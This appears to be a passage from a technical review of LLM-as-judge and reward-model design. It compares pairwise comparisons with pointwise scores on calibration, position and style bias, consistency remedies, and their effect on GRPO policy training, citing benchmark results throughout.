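
Another reason Sun and colleagues recommend comparisons across prompts is that annotators should label them more accurately. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when two outputs differ more in quality. Let the quality of outputs to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_q, and let β measure the annotators' ability. Annotators then label about 67.5% of pairs correctly when (βσ_q)² is 1, and 72.5% when it is 2.

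Two outputs usually differ more in quality when they answer different prompts, because some prompts get better answers than others. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies among the outputs to a single prompt, the variance of the quality gap doubles, and the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, comparing across prompts never lowers the expected accuracy of the labels.

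The main assumption is that the accuracy of a comparison depends only on the gap in quality between the two answers. A person can easily say which of two egg recipes is better, but may not know how to compare a recipe with a proof. Two annotators might rank such a pair differently because one considers how well each answer meets its request and the other considers how impressive each answer is. Comparing answers to similar prompts would make the task easier, but connecting the whole dataset would then take longer chains of comparisons.

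Large score gaps are also harder to estimate accurately, which follows from the same paper's error bound. Dividing a small error in a predicted probability p by p(1 − p) gives the resulting error in the score gap. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.04 when p is 50%, 0.11 when it is 90%, and about 1 when it is 99%. Lopsided comparisons therefore show which output is better but give little information about how much better it is, so a shared scale also needs comparisons between outputs of similar quality.

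Sun and colleagues also propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that takes one output at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The score is the log-odds of winning, so a score of zero means an even chance of winning. If all comparisons are within prompts, half the outputs to every prompt win, however good or bad they are, so zero means "typical for this prompt". In the example, the better proof would score above zero and the terse correct answer below it. Zero means "typical for the whole dataset" only if outputs are compared at random across prompts.

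### Adding ratings to comparisons

Ratings can also fix the offsets, since the squared error changes when the score does. Consider a loss that adds the two kinds of training together:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum of (s − z)²

Here z is a rating and λ sets how much the ratings count. The Bradley-Terry part is the same for every value of c(x), so the ratings alone determine it. For a single prompt, the best offset makes the average score of the rated outputs equal their average rating. A few ratings per prompt may be enough, and some prompts may need none if the model generalises well to them.

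A single score can't always minimize both the squared error on ratings and the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons. If two answers are rated 4 and 3, the squared error is lowest when their scores differ by 1, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies that people prefer the higher-rated answer about 73% of the time. If they actually prefer it 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.9. Using one head for ratings and another for comparisons avoids this conflict.

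In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model with two heads that share an internal representation of the text. One head learns a single score from comparisons, and the other learns several attribute scores from ratings. The researchers report that the ratings make the single score harder for a policy to exploit on unfamiliar data, and that the comparisons improve the attribute scores enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. A developer would still need the rating head for filtering, because the comparison head's own loss does not determine where its zero lies.

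Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings first and then on comparisons. This improved accuracy, but the model's scores no longer matched the rating scale. Training on both at once lets the ratings constrain the scores throughout training.

### Fixed references and calibration

A developer with a trained Bradley-Terry model can remove the offset by subtracting the score of a reference output for the same prompt. The meaning of the resulting score then depends on how good the reference is, as with the anchors in pairwise judging.

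Suppose one language model writes both references, with a quality of 3.5 for the easy question and 0 for the proof. After subtraction, the two easy answers score 0.5 and −0.5, and the two proofs score 1 and −1. The flawed proof still comes first because its reference was poor. If experts instead write references with a quality of 4 for both prompts, the easy answers score 0 and −1, and the proofs score −3 and −5. A threshold of −2 then correctly keeps both easy answers and rejects both proofs. The method needs references of equal quality, and writing those for every prompt is expensive.

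Calibrating on rated examples takes less work. The developer collects ratings for a few hundred outputs and fits a curve from the model's score to the expected rating, or to the probability that an output is acceptable. This gives the scores a readable unit. But a single increasing curve can't change their order, so the flawed proof still scores higher than both correct answers. Fitting separate curves for cooking questions and proofs would correct the average difference between the two subjects, but not the differences between prompts within each subject.

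Calibration also depends on having rated examples that resemble the outputs the judge will score, as *RealMath-Eval* illustrates. The paper tested its judges on 224 solutions by real students and 224 by language models writing as students, with experts marking both sets.

| Judge | Errors of two marks or more, model-written | Errors of two marks or more, real students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
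| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A second human marker graded 50 of the student solutions, giving the same mark as the first on 82% of them and never differing by two marks or more. A developer who calibrated Gemini on model-written solutions would expect fewer than half as many large errors as it makes on the students' solutions.

The results also show that asking a judge for an absolute mark doesn't guarantee a meaningful one. Even with a marking scheme in the input, Gemini often gave partial credit that the experts withheld, or overlooked gaps in the logic. How far its marks exceeded the experts' depended on the kind of mistake, so a developer couldn't correct them by subtracting a constant.

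### What comparisons can recover

These remedies add information from outside the within-prompt comparisons. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) examine how much information the comparisons themselves contain. They start from the data instead of assuming that every output has a true score.

For each prompt and pair of outputs, the data determine one number, the probability that the first output wins when the two meet. If A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, the estimate is 0.7. These probabilities are everything the comparisons contain about preferences. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce them exactly if, and only if, there is a positive number h for each output such that

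(how often A beats B) / (how often B beats A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair of outputs to the same prompt that appears in the data. The score is then the logarithm of h. Multiplying h by the same factor for every output to a prompt leaves all the ratios unchanged, which is the offset problem again in another form.

One way to meet the condition is to draw the winners and losers independently. A developer might, for example, take preferred outputs from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model, without matching them to each other. The score that fits such data is

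s(x, y) = log(frequency of y among the winners / frequency of y among the losers)

If an answer makes up 30% of the winners for a prompt and 10% of the losers, its score is log 3, or 1.1. This version of the score has a definite zero, where an output is equally common among winners and losers. But as with the classifier, the zero depends on which outputs the developer collected for that prompt. And if the strong model always opens with a greeting and the weak one never does, a greeting raises the score whether or not it makes the answer better.

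When no set of scores fits the data, as with a cycle, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the scores can depend on which pairs a developer chose to compare. If people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, collecting more comparisons between A and B would raise A's score relative to B's, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

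Pukdee and colleagues also find that two properties of the data determine how many comparisons a model needs: the margin (how clearly one output beats the other) and connectivity (how well the comparisons link the outputs). Reward-model datasets are usually very poorly connected. According to Sun and colleagues, a typical one compares each output only once, whereas the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 language models. A reward model can still score new outputs because its backbone detects what they have in common with old ones, but this generalisation is the only link between prompts.

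### Filtering in practice

Some systems avoid the problem by never comparing scores across prompts. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang et al., 2025) presents UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to compare two outputs or score one. To prepare data for DPO, a generator produces ten outputs for a prompt. UnifiedReward compares them in five pairs, which gives five winners and five losers. It then scores all ten, and the system keeps the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser.

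Using one score threshold for all prompts would be risky here, because UnifiedReward was trained on several datasets whose different rating scales were deliberately kept. Choosing among the ten outputs for a single prompt requires only that their scores use the same scale.

The team compared this procedure with simpler ones by training the image generator SDXL on each set of pairs, with the same training budget. They scored the resulting images automatically with PickScore and ImageReward.

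| Choice of DPO pairs | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 57.8 | 0.84 |
| Random | 58.3 | 0.75 |
| Scores only | 60.9 | 0.94 |
| Comparisons only | 62.9 | 1.01 |
| Comparisons, then scores | 68.3 | 1.09 |

Comparisons helped more than scores, and using both helped most. The size of the gain is less certain because it was measured with other reward models. The procedure also always returns a pair, so if all ten images are bad, the least bad one becomes the preferred example. A reliable absolute score would remove this limit.

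A test of video judges seems at first to show that pointwise scoring can provide such a score. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) introduce WorldRewardBench, which has about 6,000 preference pairs from 1,400 videos. Each video develops a scene from a first image, such as someone pulling away a tablecloth. The team had the same judges rate the videos separately and then in pairs, and concluded that pairwise judging agrees better with people while pointwise scoring is better calibrated.

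Qwen3.5-27B with extended thinking agreed with human preferences more often when it compared two videos than when it scored them separately. Agreement was 73.1% against 67.6% with ties excluded, and 67.7% against 57.9% with ties included. The result is more impressive because the human preferences came from ratings of single videos, which might be expected to favour a judge that also rates single videos.

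The claim about calibration is weaker because it rests on Spearman's correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones (0.63 for the same model), which compares only the order of the scores. Adding one point to all the judge's scores, or compressing them into the range from 4 to 5 without changing their order, would leave the correlation the same. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from a person, which a threshold requires.

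The benchmark's other method comes closer to an absolute score. For each video, a vision-language model answers five to seven questions with known answers, such as whether an event happened in the right order, and the score is the share it gets right. Wu and colleagues ranked eleven video generators by this share, and the result had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, compared with 0.80 for a ranking from pairwise judgements. A score of 60% also has a plain meaning, because it is based on answers to specific questions. But some scenes have harder questions than others, which would affect a filter that required 60% from every video, though not a ranking of generators tested on the same scenes.

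## Which format gives more consistent verdicts?

A consistent judge gives the same verdict when nothing that bears on quality has changed. A pairwise judge is inconsistent if its verdict changes when the two outputs swap places. A pointwise judge has no places to swap, but it can still give two unequal outputs the same score, change its score from one run to the next, or give a higher score for a confident tone. A study that measures only one of these failures can make either format look better than it is.

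### Why order matters most on close pairs

Let d be the log-odds that a judge would prefer output A to output B if order had no effect, and let b be its bias towards whichever output comes first. The log-odds that it picks the first output are then

A in first place: d + b

B in first place: −d + b

Swapping the order flips the verdict whenever d is smaller in size than b. If d is 0.4 and b is 1, the judge gives A an 80% chance when A comes first, and gives B a 65% chance when B comes first. If d is 2 and b is still 1, the judge favors A in both orders.

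The judges that Brocai and Becker tested on school texts flipped their verdicts mostly when the two texts were similar in difficulty. A judge's overall flip rate only weakly predicted how well it ranked the texts.

The size and direction of order bias vary between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports how three models compared texts from SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, choosing the second summary in 68 and the first in 38.

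Position bias also affects judges of images and sound. Bai and colleagues found that swapping two edited images often changed a vision-language model's preference. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) tests judges that compare recordings of speech. One of them, SpeechJudge, favoured the second recording, and its accuracy differed by an average of 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the correct recording came first or second. Another, Qwen2.5-Omni, favoured the first recording.

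Pointwise judges also have order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge choosing a score from a written rubric tends to prefer options at particular positions in the list. When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also changes the scores. This bias may do less harm when a developer compares two outputs, because the judge scores both with the same rubric and some of the error should cancel.

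### J1's two kinds of judge

Whitehouse and colleagues came closest to a matched test. They used GRPO to train pairwise and pointwise versions of J1 from the same Llama models, on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. About 17,000 pairs came from requests that people had sent to chatbots. For these, a language model produced the worse response by altering the request and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the worse response had a wrong final answer.

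The pairwise judge writes its reasoning and names the better response. Its training batches contained each pair in both orders, and a correct verdict earned a reward of 1. In a variant, the judge earned the reward only if it was right in both orders.

The pointwise judge receives one response, writes its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. It evaluates the two responses being compared separately, and both evaluations earn a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score.

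The table gives results on PPE's checkable problems and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. A pairwise judge is "fully right" if it picks the better response in both orders, and a pointwise judge is if it gives the better response a higher score. The last column counts each flip or tie as half right. The 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge is the variant trained to be right in both orders, while the 70-billion-parameter one was trained with the ordinary reward.

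| Judge | Test | Fully right | Flips or ties | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 70B | PPE | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| Pointwise, 70B | PPE | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
| Pairwise, 8B | PPE | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Pointwise, 8B | PPE | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise, 70B | JudgeBench | 60.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| Pointwise, 70B | JudgeBench | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |
| Pairwise, 8B | JudgeBench | 45.4% | 26.0% | 58.4% |
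| Pointwise, 8B | JudgeBench | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |

The "fully right" measure is stricter only for the pairwise judge, which has to be right in both orders, though Whitehouse and colleagues conclude from it that the pointwise judge does better on the stricter measure. A pairwise judge that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders in 25% of cases, while a pointwise judge that guessed and never tied would be right in 50%. The small pointwise judge's 53.8% is therefore much closer to what guessing would score than the small pairwise judge's 43.9%.

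Giving half credit for pointwise ties and for pairwise verdicts that flip with the order of the responses makes the two formats comparable. A system that must choose one response from each pair can run the pairwise judge once, in a random order, and will be right half the time on pairs where the verdict flips. It will also be right half the time on tied pairs if it runs the pointwise judge and breaks ties at random.

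On this measure, the pointwise lead on PPE almost disappears. The pairwise judge is 0.3 points ahead at 70 billion parameters, and the pointwise judge is 0.2 points ahead at 8 billion. On JudgeBench, the pairwise judge leads by 2.0 points at 70 billion and the pointwise judge leads by 3.3 at 8 billion. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so each of those figures has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and neither lead is reliable.

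J1 therefore gives little reason to think that either format judges better. The pairwise versions did flip more often than the pointwise versions tied, which matters to a developer deciding which verdicts to distrust. Ties are also easier to notice than flips, which a developer finds only by running the comparison again in the other order.

### Do comparisons amplify superficial qualities?

A judge can pick the same answer in both orders but for the wrong reason. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argued that comparison makes this more likely because differences in style stand out when two answers are side by side. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction, and 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench.

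| Judge | LLMBar, separate scores | LLMBar, comparison | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Separate scoring did better on the deceptive pairs, and comparison did better on the ordinary ones. However, the tests also differed in how they obtained the pointwise judges' scores. LLMBar used expected scores, while MT-Bench used plain written scores, where ties probably lowered the judges' accuracy. On LLMBar, the advantage of separate scoring shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o, which is small enough to be chance. All four models are now old, so the size of the effect in current judges is unknown.

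The judges often identified the worse answer's flaws but chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the worse answer's weaknesses. For example, a judge might write that twelve minutes gives a hard yolk when the user wanted a soft one, then choose that answer for its fluent style.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured the effect of style more directly. Four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, first compared pairs of MT-Bench answers. Another language model then wrote three new versions of the answer each judge had ranked lower, one more assertive, one wordier and one more flattering. It was told to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. The team counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten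 answer.

About 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of preferences based on separate scores from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewrite had almost the same effect, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. These rewrites represent ordinary variation in style, but in some tests of deliberate manipulation, pointwise judges were easier to manipulate than pairwise ones.

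### Do coarse scores hide small shifts?

Separate scores might flip less often because they pick up fewer differences between responses. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction and only one had a distracting style. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while the pairwise judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7%. A tie was the correct verdict here, but a judge that gave every response a 5 would have tied on every pair.

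The tie rates are also surprising, because the team says it weighted each possible score by its probability, and two such averages should almost never be exactly equal. Either the team rounded the scores or the judges put nearly all the probability on one number, and in both cases the scores behaved like whole numbers.

Whole-number scores make it harder for a rewrite to flip a pointwise verdict. If the preferred answer scores 6 and the other scores 5, raising the 5 by one point creates a tie, which doesn't count as a flip, so the rewritten answer has to gain two points. A pairwise judge that rarely declares ties has no such buffer, and a slight shift can reverse its verdict on a close pair. However, a system that breaks pointwise ties at random still picks the rewritten answer in half of them.

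The MT-Bench test also did not include a neutral rewrite, which would show how many verdicts change when a model only rephrases an answer. It did not measure whether the judges' original preferences were correct, either.

In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues did measure accuracy. They paired a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke at least one of them, then made the faulty response more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the faulty response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scoring barely changed. Coarse scores can't easily explain this result, because a judge that missed small differences would have done badly with or without the assertive tone. The experiment covers one kind of distraction and two judges, so coarse scoring may still account for part of the gap between 35% and 9%.

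### Regression heads change their verdicts too

A regression head gives continuous scores, so rounding doesn't hide small shifts. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models in *Reward Auditor*, 21 of them with regression heads, on pairs of chat responses. They made changes that should not affect which response is better, then measured how far the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred response fell.

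Translating the responses into another language significantly lowered this probability for 22 of the 26 models, and replacing key words with synonyms did so for 20. Adding a meaningless username to the end of the prompt affected it for 12. The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the username must have changed that difference in those 12 models.

A drop in probability does not necessarily reverse a verdict, and the study did not include matched pairwise judges for comparison. It shows that irrelevant changes can still affect a judge that scores outputs separately. Comparable tests of regression heads that take two outputs at once would help separate the effect of the input format from that of the readout.

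### When scores and comparisons disagree

A model can also contradict itself across formats, by giving answer A the higher score but preferring answer B in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, looked for such conflicts in about 10,800 pairs of responses. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scores on a 1-to-5 scale conflicted with pairwise verdicts in 23.3% of cases.

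Their broad definition of a conflict includes pairs where the scores were equal but the comparison had a winner, and pairs where the scores differed but the comparison was a tie. If both egg answers get a 4 and the judge then prefers A, A may be better by less than one point. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls this pattern the pairwise–pointwise gap, in which comparisons look decisive although the average scores are nearly the same. The two formats contradict each other only when they favour different answers, and the 23.3% figure doesn't show how often that happened.

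Wang and colleagues reduced the conflict rate to 14.9% without retraining the judge. They asked for scores out of 100, took the expected score, and combined the probabilities from both orders of each comparison. Combining the probabilities also made verdicts across groups of responses transitive more often. Part of the drop in conflicts follows from how a conflict is defined, because finer scores remove many ties. Where a true reversal remains, a developer can't tell from the conflict alone which format to trust.

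### Remedies and what they cost

Judging each pair in both orders is the usual remedy for position bias, and it doubles the number of runs. How a developer combines the two results matters a great deal. If the system takes a verdict from each order and treats disagreement as a tie, it throws away the strength of each preference. Subtracting one set of log-odds from the other keeps it and removes the bias:

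((d + b) − (−d + b)) / 2 = d

In the earlier example, the output in first place gets log-odds of 1.4 when A is first and 0.6 when B is first. The two verdicts conflict, but half the difference between the log-odds is 0.4 in favour of A.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a similar method that averages the verdict probabilities from the two response orders. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a brief explanation and could declare a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench, with ties counted as half right, was 56.7% when the system picked the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two. Averaging the probabilities before picking a verdict raised accuracy to 73.1%. The judge's inconsistent answers therefore contained useful information, so giving half credit when a verdict flips can understate a pairwise judge's ability. The method needs token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

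Training can also reduce flips. The 8-billion-parameter J1 had a flip rate of 36.7% on PPE when it was trained on each pair in one random order, and 36.8% when it was trained on both orders. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders cut the rate to 28.7%.

The consistency reward made the judge more consistent but not more accurate. The share of cases it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, but the share of other cases without a flip, mostly errors in both orders, also rose by 3.3 points. Average accuracy over the two orders fell from 58.8% to 58.3%. The reward makes training harder, because a correct verdict earns no reward if the judge gets the other order wrong.

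For pointwise judges, averaging several scores breaks most ties, as it did for IRPM. On PPE's checkable problems, averaging 32 scores per response raised the 70-billion-parameter J1's accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. The 65.0% counts ties as errors. With half credit for ties it would be 71.9%, so breaking ties at random would provide most of the gain. The 74.8% is also uncertain, because the scores that Whitehouse and colleagues list for the five component tests average 77.8%.

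The pairwise judge gained less from a majority vote over 32 verdicts, rising from 72.9% to 73.7%. Over both parts of PPE, the two judges then scored nearly the same, with 70.0% for the pointwise judge and 70.4% for the pairwise one. Scoring both responses 32 times takes 64 evaluations, twice as many as the pairwise vote. Late in training, the small pointwise judge wrote 300 to 400 tokens per evaluation and the pairwise judge about 500. At those lengths, judging one pair would take roughly 22,000 tokens with averaged pointwise scores and 16,000 with pairwise votes.

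Averaging doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. If a model favours the first option in a rubric, it will do so in all 32 runs, so the developer has to shuffle the options between runs. Xu and colleagues found that a few random orders were enough to reduce the error for most models, though agreement with human ratings improved mainly for models with a strong bias.

Reducing a judge's bias towards superficial style requires a different method. In PREPAIR, developed by Jeong and colleagues, the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then compares the two answers using both analyses. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the deceptive LLMBar pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, level with scoring each answer separately. When the judge wrote the two analyses with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 68.7%, so the benefit came from analysing the answers separately first. On the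 ordinary MT-Bench pairs, however, PREPAIR lowered the same judge's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%. PREPAIR adds one run of the judge per answer, but a developer can store and reuse the analyses.

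## Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Researchers disagree about how well a judge's accuracy on a benchmark predicts how well it trains a policy. A benchmark tests the judge on a fixed set of outputs, but a policy in training writes new outputs after every update, and the judge's rewards have to keep improving the policy.

Generative judges often do better on the fixed tests. Song and colleagues compared a regression head and a generative judge, both built on Qwen3-32B, trained on HelpSteer3 and judging one output at a time. The head averaged 71.6 on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and the generative judge averaged 77.2. Higher accuracy may not produce a better policy, though, because GRPO and similar algorithms need a number for each output, and two judges that rank outputs equally well can produce very different numbers.

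### One judge, several rewards

*RRC* (ranking-based reward construction) tests how much the results depend on how a judge's verdicts are converted into rewards. The team trained a regression head and a generative pairwise judge from each of two Llama models on the 40,500 comparisons in HelpSteer3. They then used each judge as the reward model for GRPO, with eight outputs per prompt.

The generative judge picks the better of two outputs, so the team had to turn its verdicts into rewards. In the usual method, as in GRAM, an output's reward is the probability that the judge prefers it to one reference response. The team's own method instead counts how many comparisons an output wins, either against the other seven outputs in its group or against eight anchors that a fixed reference policy generated in advance.

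The table gives the trained policies' win rates on AlpacaEval2, where a language model compares their answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. All these policies reason before they answer.

| Reward | Llama policy, 3B judge | Llama policy, 8B judge | Qwen policy, 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| Regression head | 30.5 | 33.2 | 27.8 |
| Token probability, after reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 | 30.9 |
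| Token probability, without reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 | 28.4 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 | 33.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 34.5 |

In the first column, the generative judge leads the head by 0.9 points when token probabilities are the reward and by 5.9 points when wins within the group are the reward. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 31% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. The probability reward led the head by more in the other two columns, by 2.6 and 3.1 points, but win counts beat the probability reward in all three.

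The comparison with the regression head is not fully matched, because HelpSteer3 includes explanations that people wrote for their preferences, and only the generative judge learned from them. Some of the judge's lead may come from this extra information. The comparison between win counts and probabilities doesn't have this problem, because both rewards come from the same judge.

Win counts also use more comparisons per output, so the team gave the probability reward the same number of queries. With the 3B judge, the Llama policy reached 32.8 when the reward was a majority vote over the repeated verdicts and 30.1 when it was the average probability, both well below the 36.4 from win counts. Extra computation therefore explains little of the gain.

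*RRC* attributes much of the problem to probabilities collapsing toward 0 or 1 after reasoning. A pointwise generative judge trained on the same dataset gave a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 in only 11.7% of cases. But removing the reasoning, which should prevent the collapse, raised the result by one point in the first column and lowered it in the other two. The choice of opponents may matter more. If all eight outputs clearly beat the single reference, they get nearly the same reward, however much they differ. Comparing them with one another or with varied anchors can still separate them.

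### Scores that lie close together

Two other papers also trace poor training to the spread of the scores, but they predict opposite problems. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that training suffers when the scores in a group are close together. A pointwise judge often gives similar images almost the same score, and GRPO magnifies the trivial differences when it divides by the standard deviation, as described earlier for regression heads. The policy then learns whatever superficial feature produced those differences. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage".

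To fix this, they have a pairwise judge compare all the images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. They tested the method by training the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per group. The table compares training on win rates with training on scores from two pointwise judges. UniGenBench and T2I-CompBench measure how well images follow their prompts, and ImageReward is a reward model that none of the training runs used.

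| Reward | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 48.17 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 46.77 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 50.20 | 1.38 |
| Pairwise win rates | 69.46 | 51.85 | 1.44 |

Training on win rates gave the best result in every column. Its largest lead was on UniGenBench, which the team built and which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Training on HPSv2 scores produced oversaturated images, and training on UnifiedReward scores made them unnaturally dark. The policy trained on win rates avoided both faults.

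However, the experiment changed the judge as well as the form of the reward. The pairwise verdicts came from UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons in writing and may be a better judge of images than HPSv2 or UnifiedReward. A closer test would rank the images in each group by their UnifiedReward scores and train on the win rates implied by those ranks. This would keep the same judge and require no new comparisons.

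Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that scores close together make training too slow. They study reward variance, which measures how far a reward model separates the outputs a policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn outputs. They prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount:

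minimum time ∝ 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the other terms in the bound stay the same, cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value raises the minimum training time tenfold. An accurate reward model can still have low variance, because it can rank every output correctly while giving them all nearly the same score. In a simplified setting where each output has its own adjustable probability, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. Training with the inaccurate model is faster because it scores one good output much higher than everything else.

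Their experiments used ArmoRM's scores as the standard of quality. They trained five reward models to imitate its preferences and built a sixth by compressing the gaps between its scores without changing their order, which made the sixth perfectly accurate. With all the models' scores on a common scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.111 and improved the policy, Pythia 2.8B, much more slowly than the imitations, including one with a variance of 0.630 that was only 66% accurate on the policy's own outputs. Training directly on ArmoRM, which had a variance of 0.256, was also slower at first than training on an imitation.

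After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

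The best reward model also depends on the policy, because one that separates a weak policy's outputs may give nearly equal scores to everything a stronger policy writes. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no reward model was best for every policy. Policies trained with the reward model whose scores had the highest variance always gained the most on that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate, so their true quality didn't rise to match. For best-of-n, however, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

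### A four-output test

Suppose a policy writes four outputs of very different quality for one prompt, and a regression head scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. For another prompt, it writes four nearly identical outputs, which the head scores 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05. A pairwise judge compares every pair within each group and ranks the outputs in the same order as the head.

| Output | Score, varied group | Score, similar group | GRPO advantage from scores, either group | Wins, either group | GRPO advantage from wins |
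|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3.00 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.34 |
| Second | 2 | 3.01 | −0.53 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Third | 3 | 3.02 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3.05 | 1.60 | 3 | 1.34 |

GRPO magnifies trivial differences, as Wang and colleagues argue, because the group of similar outputs gets the same advantages as the varied group. But win counts are also identical in both groups, so using them still gives the similar outputs full-sized advantages.

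No change of reward can avoid this, unless it makes all the outputs tie. Dividing by the standard deviation fixes the average squared advantage in a group of G outputs at 1:

(A₁² + A₂² + … + A_G²) / G = 1

Wang and colleagues derive a factor of 1/(standard deviation) in the policy's gradient and conclude that updates grow as the scores bunch together. But that factor multiplies each score's distance from the group mean, which shrinks in the same proportion as the standard deviation. Win rates start with a far larger variance than the scores in the similar group (0.139 compared with 0.00035), but GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that difference too.

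Multiplying all the rewards by a constant should therefore have no effect. *RRC* multiplies each win count by 0.1 and reports that policies got worse when this factor rose above 1. It attributes this to amplified noise, but a likelier cause is that larger win rewards reduce the relative influence of a second reward for correct formatting.

Win counts do protect against extreme scores. If a flaw in the head raised the fourth output's score from 6 to 30, the other three would get advantages of −0.66, −0.58 and −0.49, and training would hardly distinguish between them, but their win counts wouldn't change. However, win counts discard the size of each gap. In the varied group, the fourth output scores 3 points higher than the third and the second scores 1 point higher than the first, but both differences count as one win.

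Win counts only partly reflect the size of these gaps, although *RRC* says that they do and that a good reward should. A judge with consistent verdicts always spreads eight outputs evenly from 0 to 7 wins, however much they differ in quality. The strongest version of the group method replaces the raw counts with positions in a single ranking, which removes cycles and forces equal spacing. This change raised AlpacaEval2 results by 0.6 points with the 3B judge and 1.9 with the 8B judge, so a reliable order seems to have mattered more than the size of the gaps.

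When the four outputs are equally good, a judge that must choose a winner can't give them equal rewards, because the six wins from six comparisons can't be divided equally among four outputs. If the judge guesses at random, the outputs end up with 0, 1, 2 and 3 wins in 37.5% of cases, as though they had a clear order. Over many prompts these random advantages should mostly cancel, so they mainly waste computation. Systematic biases don't cancel, so if a judge slightly favors dark images, it will choose the darker of two equally good images every time, and the policy will learn to darken its images. A biased regression head could have the same effect.

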